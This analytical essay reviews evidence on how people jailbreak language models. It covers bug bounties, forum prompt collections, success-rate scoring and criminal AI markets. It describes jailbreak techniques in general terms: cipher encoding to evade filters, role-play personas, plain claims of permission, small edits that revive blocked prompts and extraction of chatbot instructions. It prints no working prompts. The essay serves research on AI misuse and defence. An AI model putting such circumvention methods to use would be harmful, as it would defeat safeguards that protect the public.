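Companies that pay for jailbreaks often want to keep them secret, as attackers do. Many run bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and any communications. OpenAI had imposed the same condition in July 2025 and again that August.

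This secrecy has a benefit, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons questions could help someone build such a weapon. But successful participants also can't tell other researchers what worked, so their methods are missing from public datasets regardless of how effective or common those methods are.

Anthropic's approach is more mixed. It has run an invitation-only bounty through the security company HackerOne, offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, some of this testing involved safeguards it had not yet released, so participants were attacking a system that ordinary misusers could not reach. The company also ran an open challenge in February 2025, which HackerOne describes in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Under its general *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish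 the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing, but an invitation-only bounty can set stricter terms.

Many other companies don't want reports of jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, eight excluded them and three accepted them.

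The vendors' reasons suggest that many of them see jailbreaks as different from ordinary security flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Other vendors excluded AI problems because they couldn't reproduce them reliably or saw no measurable effect on security. Someone who finds a jailbreak in one of these products can't get a reward from the vendor, and may post the jailbreak, sell it or forget about it.

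Piao and colleagues could not measure everything that vendors accept, because ten of the vendors ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. The study therefore covers what vendors say publicly about jailbreaks, but not how many they buy privately or what methods those jailbreaks use.

Sometimes a company releases part of this hidden material. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, assembles 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from the company's bug bounty, five from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and eight from published work. The paper describes each method briefly but withholds the full templates.

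Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers to disguise requests or answers, whereas role-play dominates collections of prompts from public forums. One likely reason is that many of the 28 were developed to bypass biological-weapons safeguards, and encoding is a natural way to hide a forbidden topic from a filter. Zhu and colleagues also selected the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques, so the proportions partly reflect their choices.

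This collection is not a sample of what criminals keep secret, because expert testers work for a reward or a salary, choose methods that suit the rules of the test, and don't need to carry out a crime afterwards. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs used no sophisticated encoding. The collection does show that public prompts are a poor guide to what skilled people try when paid to defeat a well-defended model.

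### How large the hidden stock could be

All of this could be true even if very few superior jailbreaks were in private hands. An outsider can't tell a well-hidden method from one that doesn't exist. The belief in a large hidden stock becomes unfalsifiable if its holders explain each failure to find it by assuming that attackers are more careful or that detection is worse.

There are also good reasons to expect the stock of private methods to be small. Attackers have little reason to develop a difficult method if an easy one works, and some researchers argue that criminals rarely innovate. Ablon and Bogart note that most software attacks use flaws that are already public, because so many people fail to install the fixes. Deceptive email, another major form of attack, usually needs no software flaw. Ablon and Bogart conclude that zero-days may matter little to cybersecurity as a whole. People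 seeking forbidden help from AI have even more alternatives, since they can rephrase a request, copy a public prompt or download an uncensored model.

A secret method is also not necessarily a better one. Attackers began using nearly all of the flaws in the 2021 review before the software's makers knew about them, yet Stone found that most were ordinary types of flaw. Private jailbreaks may likewise be mostly new versions of familiar techniques. If so, defenders who prepare for a whole family of techniques would have some protection against versions they have never seen.

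The RAND study is the best reply to this argument. The supplier had more than a hundred exploits that outsiders had no evidence of until it shared its data, and some had been secret for years. But the supplier had paying customers and a product that took skill to make, and most people who want help with a phishing email don't need anything comparable. The study therefore shows that a large hidden stock is possible, but not that one exists for jailbreaks.

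Indirect evidence can sometimes help show whether a method is being kept secret or doesn't exist. Stone inferred that attackers were using undetected phone exploits partly because a broker paid at least twice as much for them as for comparable attacks on desktop computers. For platforms where fewer people look for attacks, such as Linux and macOS, Stone pointed to job adverts for people who could attack them. Such evidence is weaker for jailbreaks. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or simply to attract more testers.

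How much a hidden stock of methods matters depends on the target. Ablon and Bogart doubt that zero-days matter much, except against well-protected systems that attackers can't enter any other way. The equivalent for AI would be a hosted model with strong safeguards against help with biological weapons. Private methods could be a tiny share of all jailbreaks and still account for most of the successful ones against such a model.

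## What people post on open forums and prompt-sharing sites

Posting a jailbreak openly exposes it to the provider, so most posts probably come from people who could do without the method if it stopped working. But forum jailbreaks are the easiest for outsiders to study, and much of what researchers believe about real users' methods is based on these posts.

The best-known collection is the one by Shen and colleagues. It covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, so its figures are dated, but researchers still rely on them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026) cites the collection's 131 "jailbreak communities" on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. These communities are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Software grouped the prompts by how many edits it would take to turn one into another.

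### How Shen and colleagues built the collection

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources and classed 1,405 of them (about 9%) as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels that users had chosen.

| Source | Which prompts they counted as jailbreaks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Two general ChatGPT forums on Reddit | Those in posts that users had labelled "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas" | 200 |
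| r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum for jailbreaks | All | 225 |
| Six servers on Discord, a chat platform | Those with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" | 469 |
| FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site | Those that users had tagged "jailbreak" | 405 |
| AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library | Those with the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text | 25 |
| JailbreakChat, a site for jailbreaks | All | 79 |
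| Two existing prompt datasets | Those that two of the researchers judged to be jailbreaks | 2 |

On Reddit, the researchers looked for the forums with the most posts mentioning ChatGPT and chose three. The largest, r/ChatGPT, had 163,549 posts but supplied 176 jailbreaks, because they used only posts with the right label. They then searched those posts for the standard layouts that members used for sharing prompts, such as tables. This left out jailbreaks that users had not labelled, had described in ordinary conversation or had shared only in a reply.

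Discord servers are harder to find, since people need an invitation link to join. Shen and colleagues searched the public directory Disboard for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 servers with the most members and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. This search could miss servers that were small, focused on another company's model or not listed in the directory. Groups that want to hide their methods from providers have the most reason to stay unlisted.

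Data from the prompt-sharing sites also depends on tags. Some users may add a "jailbreak" tag to attract readers, and others may leave it off to avoid moderators. The results also reflected the focus on ChatGPT. FlowGPT requires users to say which model a prompt is for, and about 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a change in users' habits. The shift in sources also affects any trend in technique, because two of the 11 largest clusters of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, and both were among the newest. Any increase in story-based jailbreaks in late 2023 might partly reflect the growth of one website.

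To check the labels, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the regular prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. But a stricter definition gives a much lower count. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) needed examples for training software to detect jailbreaks, and they counted only reusable ones that work with many different forbidden requests. They took 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' released dataset and removed duplicates, which left 2,674, of which only about 900 met their definition. Many of the others were written for a single purpose, and some were harmful requests with no jailbreak at all.

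Newer collections are smaller and also have selection problems. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 methods from online communities between January and May 2025. On Reddit, its software prioritized threads with many comments relative to upvotes, on the theory that lively discussion often signals an important discovery. It then filtered posts by keyword and used a language model to judge their relevance. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat to current models. Their tests may show that it works better than technical tricks, but a sample chosen partly for the discussion it provoked can't show which methods attackers use most.

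### A few regulars and many one-time posters

In the collection by Shen and colleagues, 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, contributed about 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific was a Discord user who shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. Counting prompts therefore gives a lot of weight to the habits of a few enthusiasts.

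Shen and colleagues infer from the accounts with only one post that most people sharing jailbreaks are amateurs. That is plausible, although such an account could also belong to an experienced user who has several.

Data from forums and prompt-sharing sites misses people who use jailbreaks without posting them, and there seem to be a great many of them. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter, 231 people, said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Since 36% of adults in the initial, nearly representative sample were weekly users, this implies that about 9% of UK adults, or several million people, had made such an attempt. The definition is broad enough to include people who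 only rephrased a harmless request, but even a small fraction of that number would far exceed the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found worldwide.

Prompts that spread widely are also more likely to enter a collection. About 91% of the 131 clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. A researcher who checks a few forums every few months would find most of the large clusters and miss many of the small ones.

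Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts in the larger clusters may have spread because they worked, but they found only a small difference in success rates. On an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the largest clusters got answers to forbidden questions 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample of 129 prompts from the rest. Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and eight of them came from Discord. An analyst who studied only the largest clusters would have missed all 16.

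### What earns a post attention

According to Piet and colleagues, JailbreakChat users submitted candidate prompts, the site published them after brief vetting, and logged-in visitors voted them up or down. The prompts with the most net votes appeared at the top. Visitors could change their votes later, but a prompt that stopped working would keep its position unless enough of them did. More visitors also saw the high-ranking prompts and could vote for them.

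The site favoured reusable templates, in which a user only has to replace a placeholder with their request. Strangers can easily test a template, and it is easier to share than a false pretext that fits one person's situation or a long conversation in which the user gradually wears down a refusal. Researchers can strengthen this bias when they clean the data. Piet and colleagues dropped prompts that needed more than one message or had no placeholder, which left 76 from JailbreakChat. This bias may help explain why forum collections contain so many elaborate characters, while the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs mostly relied on a plain claim of permission.

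In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had tried to make language models misbehave, for *Summon a Demon and Bind it*. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's social media post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer. Another, who had done improvised comedy, regarded posting the results and replying to the audience as part of the play. Several others made a game of getting the model to say something outrageous, such as recommending cannibalism. Novelty and humour clearly helped such posts attract attention, but they are weak evidence of whether a method would help a criminal.

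According to Inie and colleagues, most of the community's knowledge circulated as screenshots scattered across the internet. A screenshot shows a surprising answer but may omit earlier messages, failed attempts and the model's settings. Collections of text can also miss prompts inside images. Shen and colleagues included a dataset of 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, but none were jailbreaks.

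### Why people post

Inie and colleagues found that people attacked models mainly out of curiosity, for fun and because they worried about the harm the technology might do. Some did it for work or hoped it would lead to a job, and many mentioned the social credit they got for adding something valuable to the discussion. None described a malicious purpose.

This last result is unsurprising given how the researchers chose participants. They first contacted the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. They also define the practice they studied as open and non-malicious, so a fraudster with a private jailbreak would not have qualified. The interviews are good evidence about the motives of prominent posters in the winter of 2022–23, but not about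 the motives of misusers or even less visible forum members.

The survey by Grosse and Ebert doesn't depend on anyone having posted. Participants could choose more than one reason, and they gave three about equally often: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some thought the refusal had been a mistake, including one who was writing a book with a gory scene. Participants may have been reluctant to admit worse motives, even though the survey was anonymous.

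It is harder to say how much forum jailbreaking involves sexual content or role-play. When Piet and colleagues relabelled the Shen data, they removed 1,036 of the 2,674 prompts (39%) as single-purpose role-play meant to produce explicit content. All 1,036 came from FlowGPT. Such material can therefore make up a large part of a jailbreak dataset, but the figure mostly reflects one website in 2023. It is also approximate, because the researchers identified the prompts by keyword.

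More recent studies confirm the demand but don't measure its share. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who use the role-play service Character.AI, found that some sought jailbreaking advice on Reddit to get around the service's limits on sexual role-play. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit forums about AI companions and found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with them. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. The paper warns against treating these figures as a measure of how people use companions, since some forums prohibit explicit material and users may prefer not to discuss it with strangers.

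The 8% and 39% figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged. Both depend heavily on what a site allows and what its users are willing to show. The evidence doesn't support the common assumption that forum jailbreaking is mostly for entertainment, but it also gives no reliable figure for the share aimed at serious harm.

### Why posted success is unreliable

Many posters, and many researchers, count a jailbreak as successful if the model doesn't refuse. This can badly overstate how well the jailbreak works. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, when they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had shown only the beginning of an answer, which appeared to contain bomb-making instructions. The complete answers that Souly and colleagues examined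 were generally vague or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

They then designed a stricter test called StrongREJECT. A language model checks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, with each rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A cheerful answer with no useful content scores 0, just as a refusal does.

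To check the new test, Souly and colleagues had five people rate answers that four models had given to 17 jailbreak methods, some of which came from social media and JailbreakChat. The team first used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but so few of the jailbreaks worked that they had to add Dolphin, an uncensored model, to get enough harmful answers. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tended to rank the methods in the opposite order from the human raters. The new test was off by about 0.01 on average.

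Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. In two experiments, Souly and colleagues found that models gave significantly worse answers when prompts were rewritten in the ways jailbreaks require. A user who disguises a request may therefore avoid a refusal but get a worse answer. The effect may be weaker in recent models, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

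The StrongREJECT paper mainly criticises claims by researchers, who at least report how they measured success. Forum users often provide only a screenshot, so their claims deserve even more caution. Researchers still have problems with scoring, too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers measure success rates, includes the StrongREJECT instructions, which tell the scoring model to give the higher mark when in doubt, so even a stricter test can be generous to borderline answers.

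Posters who never tried asking directly can also credit a jailbreak for an answer the model would have given anyway. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the supposedly forbidden questions when asked directly. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak but only 90% with one, because some jailbreaks made the model stay in character and reject the task.

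A claim that a jailbreak works can soon become outdated. The prompts from the largest clusters worked 69% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. When Gasmi and colleagues tried posted methods from 2025 on nine commercial models, success rates were 1.3% for methods from GitHub, 2.1% for Reddit and 2.8% for Discord. The studies used different prompts, models and tests, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much safeguards improved. Still, the low success rates on later models mean that a forum archive may consist mostly of methods that no longer work on the models people use.

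Shen and colleagues noticed that forum users often discussed in the comments whether a shared jailbreak worked. A collection that keeps the prompts but not the comments loses that information.

### How the public record disappears

Forum evidence also depends on the forums staying open. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. It remained online for some time, and Piet and colleagues later reconstructed its votes from 188 copies that the Internet Archive saved between February and December 2023. Shen and colleagues also relied on third-party archives for their Reddit posts, and had to switch archives in March 2023. Without such copies, later researchers would have only the data that earlier researchers chose to keep.

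The largest known loss came on December 18, 2025, when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that the subreddit had more than 229,000 members, up from the 13,500 that Shen and colleagues recorded in 2023. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site, and members said they had received no warning.

Reddit's notice did not explain what the forum had done. Some users suspected that jailbreak prompts threatened Reddit's deals to supply data to AI companies, but PiunikaWeb presents this as speculation. Another possible cause emerged a few days later in a WIRED investigation, which the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) relayed. It described a Reddit thread where users exchanged ways to turn photos of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. Reddit removed a request and the resulting image after WIRED contacted it,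 and said it had also banned the forum that hosted the thread. The timing suggests that the banned forum was probably r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms at about the same time. From January 15, 2026, they prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and X could close the accounts of people who broke them. A user who posts a screenshot of a jailbroken Grok on X may now be giving the company evidence of a violation.

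Members of the banned Reddit forum began moving to Discord, and some put their prompts on decentralised platforms. Shen and colleagues found that even before the ban, Discord members were explicitly asking others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Inie and colleagues also learned of an invitation-only group on Slack, a workplace chat service, for people who test models professionally. So part of the discussion was already private in early 2023.

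Discord may be becoming more visible. *Discord change will expose tabletop RPG chat to AI scraping* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Discord was making servers with more than 1,000 members discoverable on the web unless they opted out. This could help researchers find large servers, but jailbreak groups that want privacy can opt out or stay small.

These changes make trends hard to interpret. If a researcher found half as many jailbreaks on Reddit in 2026 as in 2025, the ban alone could explain the drop. The remaining public posts would also come increasingly from people who don't mind attention from providers, making the posts less representative.

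### Whether public prompts matter anyway

Public prompts could still matter if unskilled misusers copy them. Most people who want forbidden help have little expertise, and a ready-made template saves them from having to invent a method. The larger clusters in the Shen collection show that users reposted and adapted popular prompts, and AI companies have even seen state-backed hackers copy public jailbreaks. An old prompt can also work on a newer model, as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test showed.

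But nobody has measured how many misusers do this. When Piet and colleagues simulated the jailbreaks people might use each day, they assumed that novices chose prompts in proportion to the votes each prompt had received on JailbreakChat. That is reasonable for building a dataset, but they had no data on what novices actually chose.

Unskilled users may not need to copy other people's jailbreaks. If a jailbreak looks much like an ordinary message, many people can write their own. Inie and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which 92 people from varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak models, and those without special training did so effectively. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on measures such as length and vocabulary variety. The differences were mostly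 negligible, even for material from specialised jailbreak communities, although the paper acknowledges that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist outside its data.

Public prompts are worth blocking even if only a minority of misusers rely on them, because blocking them takes fairly little work. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data. Nine months later it missed only 5.5% of jailbreaks, up from 0.2% at first. Most of their test cases came from the simulation based on JailbreakChat's votes, so this mainly shows that popular templates changed slowly.

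Blocking only a prompt's exact wording may not stop edited versions of it. After most of the 2023 prompts had stopped working on GPT-3.5, Shen and colleagues revived some of them with small changes to the text. The success rate of the best prompt from the large clusters rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Someone who copies a public prompt, sees it fail and makes a few edits may therefore succeed with a version that appears in no public collection.

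## What criminal forums and markets reveal

Many people who post jailbreaks on Reddit or FlowGPT are curious or bored, and few seem to be planning a crime. Researchers who want to study people planning crimes turn to underground forums and markets, where members trade malware, stolen data and advice on fraud. Members' intentions are clearer there, but sellers exaggerate and some members aren't criminals. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, warn that an unknown number of the posts they analysed may have come from security analysts posing as criminals.

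### From 13,353 listings to three prompts

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of AI services sold to criminals. Its data end in October 2023, so the products it covers are out of date, but it shows unusually well how evidence is lost between the adverts and the final dataset.

| Stage | Number left | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| Listings collected from nine markets and forums | 13,353 | Starting point |
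| Adverts for malicious AI services | 25 | Most listings offered something else |
| Distinct services | 14 | Some services had several adverts |
| Services the researchers obtained | 9 | One seller refused, three took payment and delivered nothing, and the researchers never got a fifth service |
| Jailbreak prompts recovered from those services | 3 | Some services used no jailbreak, and others hid theirs |

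Removing thousands of unrelated listings did little harm, although GPT-4 did the first round of sorting and may have rejected some relevant adverts. The later losses matter more. The researchers asked each seller for a free sample before offering to pay. They obtained two services that way and bought seven. They paid for three more, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked what it could do, and turned them away.

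The researchers have no sample of WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two criminal products that forum members mentioned most often in the 2025 discussions studied by Dupont and colleagues. The nine samples make the market look more genuine than it was if the missing services were frauds, and cruder than it was if some belonged to unusually careful sellers. Other buyers also complained that they had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, which makes fraud more likely in that case.

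Lin and colleagues also released 182 jailbreak prompts, but only three came from services on sale, so the set is not a sample of what criminals use. The other 179 came from public chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, where anyone can build a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. The researchers searched both platforms by keyword, used software to flag chatbots with unsafe descriptions, and kept those that produced usable malware, phishing emails or scam websites when asked. They copied 127 prompts that the chatbots' makers had left visible and got the other 52 by inducing chatbots to reveal their instructions.

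This procedure shows what the chatbots could do, but not who used them or why. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots, but their users may have been hobbyists like those who share jailbreaks there. The 182 prompts also exclude most failures, because the researchers discarded chatbots that gave no usable answer.

A collection of jailbreaks also leaves out services that didn't need one. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed customers' requests to older OpenAI models that had few safeguards. Both services stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

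### Adverts, payments and working products

Twenty-four of the 25 adverts were still online in March 2024, but only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. An analyst who counted only adverts would have seen almost no decline.

Payments are better evidence of demand. WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments, worth $28,325, between July and September 2023. But the researchers paid for WormGPT and got nothing, so other customers may not have received any AI either.

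Price was a poor guide to quality among the services that did exist. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed badly at writing malware, phishing emails and scam websites, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did better at most of these tasks. The researchers also asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled, and none of those worked against the system.

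The researchers then looked for the services' output in real attacks and found no match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because the search would probably have missed even daily use. For malware, the researchers searched a public database for exact copies of the files they had generated, but a language model rarely writes the same program twice. They compared their phishing emails with only 71 real ones.

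By 2025 the market had more named tools, but it was unclear whether it had more distinct products. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI tools across 50 discussions, but only six of the tools came up more than twice. Experienced forum members dismissed several as scams or as mainstream models with a jailbreak added.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched three of the forums from the earlier *Malla* study for uncensored models. Of 16,106 listings, 32 were relevant. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, skilled users explained how to build a free substitute for the paid services. The researchers searched for the names of models they had already identified, so they would have missed any seller who concealed which model a product used. The listings show that criminals can find instructions for avoiding hosted models, but not how many follow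 them.

### What the Cambridge study found

The most detailed evidence on whether criminals use these products comes from Hughes and colleagues, who work with a database kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of their results, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, describes an analysis of 100 million posts, which is roughly the size of the database. A search for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model" returned 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

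The researchers found that forum members often discussed "dark AI", products sold as unrestricted models for criminals, but rarely described using it. Until late 2024, developers advertised new products on most of the major forums. Other members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime in very general terms. Many reviews were unfavourable, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak.

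AI was more useful in schemes that earn very little per victim or web page and so depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, write e-books for sale and keep up conversations in romance scams. Much of this work, like routine programming, requires no jailbreak, so if forum members are typical of criminals, jailbreaks account for only part of criminal AI use.

The August 2026 version of the study extends the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads for this update. They report that forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, as legitimate programmers were doing. Most of the code was generic, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods had become more elaborate. Members also noticed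 more scams by people falsely claiming to resell access to Claude.

The number of threads grew by about 77,000 in seven months, after roughly 98,000 in the previous three years. A surge in talk about AI could explain this, but so could broader data collection. The totals therefore don't establish how quickly interest grew.

### When a language model chooses the evidence

Hughes and colleagues chose their first 3,203 threads in three ways. They took 300 at random from different forums and periods, and another 300 at random from groups of threads on similar topics. For the remaining 2,603, they had a language model sort all 97,895 threads and pick out those about using AI for hacking or about "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and an AI writes it.

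About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but they were longer and more detailed than the randomly chosen threads, and they greatly overrepresented discussions of coding. They also left out uses of AI that appeared in the random samples and were far more common on the forums. The researchers concluded that the model's picks would have been "wholly misleading" by themselves. The model was also almost always wrong when classifying whether a thread described someone overcoming a barrier, changing their methods or merely discussing the technology.

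An analyst can read what a model selects to check that it is relevant, but has to read a random sample of the rest to learn what the model missed. A provider has a similar problem when estimating its detection rate, because a filter may be right about most of the attacks it flags and still miss the most common kind.

This lesson also applies to the study's own results. The model selected 81% of the threads in the first close reading, although the random samples and the 20,000 further discussions provided a check. The 2026 update is more exposed because the model selected all but 27 of its 575 threads. The model was selecting for discussions of coding, so it's unsurprising that coding dominates the results. A separate keyword count does support the finding about Claude, as it shows that threads mentioning Claude increased rapidly in early 2026. Conclusions about what had become rare or common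 among criminals in general have less support.

Dupont and colleagues asked a similar AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads from the first seven months of 2025. After reading AI-generated summaries, they kept 163. They excluded discussions about making sexual images, which came mainly from forums with less skilled users and seemed peripheral to their question. Getting around safeguards made up 12.8% of the themes they coded in the remaining threads. That figure measures how often the subject came up in a selected set of conversations, not the share of criminals who use jailbreaks.

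### Short-lived jailbreaks

According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members had some early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated after late 2024. Working methods became harder to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Members increasingly shared established jailbreaks for models they could run themselves, since no provider could update those models to block the jailbreaks. But these models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware.

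The researchers take this as evidence that guardrails, the safeguards that make models refuse, hinder misuse. A determined person can still get past them, but repeatedly finding new methods takes time and makes it harder to run a large operation. They see the same effect in services that charge for sexualised images of real people. One seller in 2023 asked $1 per picture. People wouldn't need to pay if any chatbot produced such images on request, and when Grok made them easy to create in early 2026, abuse spread widely. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well safeguards work, although competition between sellers could also push prices down.

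The forum evidence is strongest for beginners. People who depend on shared jailbreaks were complaining that they couldn't find any, and they had little reason to invent the problem. The evidence is weaker for skilled attackers, who may have stopped sharing because sharing gets a method blocked. The short lifetimes also apply only to jailbreaks that were shared. A private method could last much longer without affecting these results.

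The Cisco Talos logs, in which a plain claim of permission usually worked, seem to contradict the forum complaints. Part of the explanation may be that many forum members wanted a reusable method that would remove all of a model's restrictions, while the attackers in the logs needed help with a specific task. If so, safeguards could be making general jailbreaks scarce while still failing against a believable excuse.

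### How far talk reflects use

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, for 32 AI terms. This keyword search provides a check that doesn't depend on a language model's choices. Of about 373,000 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 (0.3%) contained at least one of the terms. General models such as ChatGPT accounted for 968 matches, and products made for crime, such as WormGPT, for 109. This fits the Cambridge finding that dark AI attracted less interest than mainstream tools.

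Most of the matches, 62%, came from the hacking community. Only eight came from the two communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money. Those two communities are small, but they would have had about 52 matches if their members had mentioned AI at the overall rate for the nine communities. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that criminals have adopted AI heavily where they exchange knowledge but hardly at all where they carry out fraud.

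The counts don't support such a strong conclusion. Hackers discuss their tools because hacking forums are for discussing tools. A fraudster who uses ChatGPT to improve an email to a bank has no particular reason to mention it when asking how to move the money. Someone can also mention AI without using it, by sharing a news story or complaining about machine-written posts. The communities do differ in how often they mention AI, but this may reflect what they discuss more than how much their members use it.

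Hughes and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they interpret trends. Discussion of dark AI faded, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites also faded after an early peak, but the researchers suggest this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. They base this on reading the threads. The falling counts alone wouldn't show whether people had given up on a tool or learned to use it.

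The counts may also be incomplete. The researchers tested the software that grouped threads by topic on six boards devoted to AI on one site, and the software failed to assign 44% of the threads there to any topic. It was especially likely to miss new subjects, because it needed at least ten similar threads to form a group.

### Do criminals rarely innovate?

The forums contain few sophisticated jailbreaks, which Hughes and colleagues explain by arguing that the criminal underground has never produced much new technology. Inventing a new class of attack takes research skills, equipment and money, which academics, security companies and governments have and most forum members lack. Criminals usually copy existing scripts and put their ingenuity into business models, such as renting out an attack tool instead of selling it. If this is right, elaborate jailbreaks are missing from the forums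 because nobody there is inventing them, not because members are keeping them secret.

Other evidence supports this view. Members of one forum studied by Dupont and colleagues shared academic papers on jailbreaking and discussed whether the methods might help them, so the ideas were coming from researchers. The Cisco Talos logs also lack sophisticated encoding, and reluctance to post can't explain this because the logs became public by accident.

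Hughes and colleagues also argue that when criminals find something that works, others usually start selling tools, tutorials or support for it. The researchers found no such trade in AI tools for tasks such as running networks of hijacked computers, and infer that few people were using AI successfully for these purposes. This inference is reasonable for products that take skill to make, but less convincing where mainstream software already does the job. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own tools. In such cases, many people could be using AI without any criminal trade developing around it.

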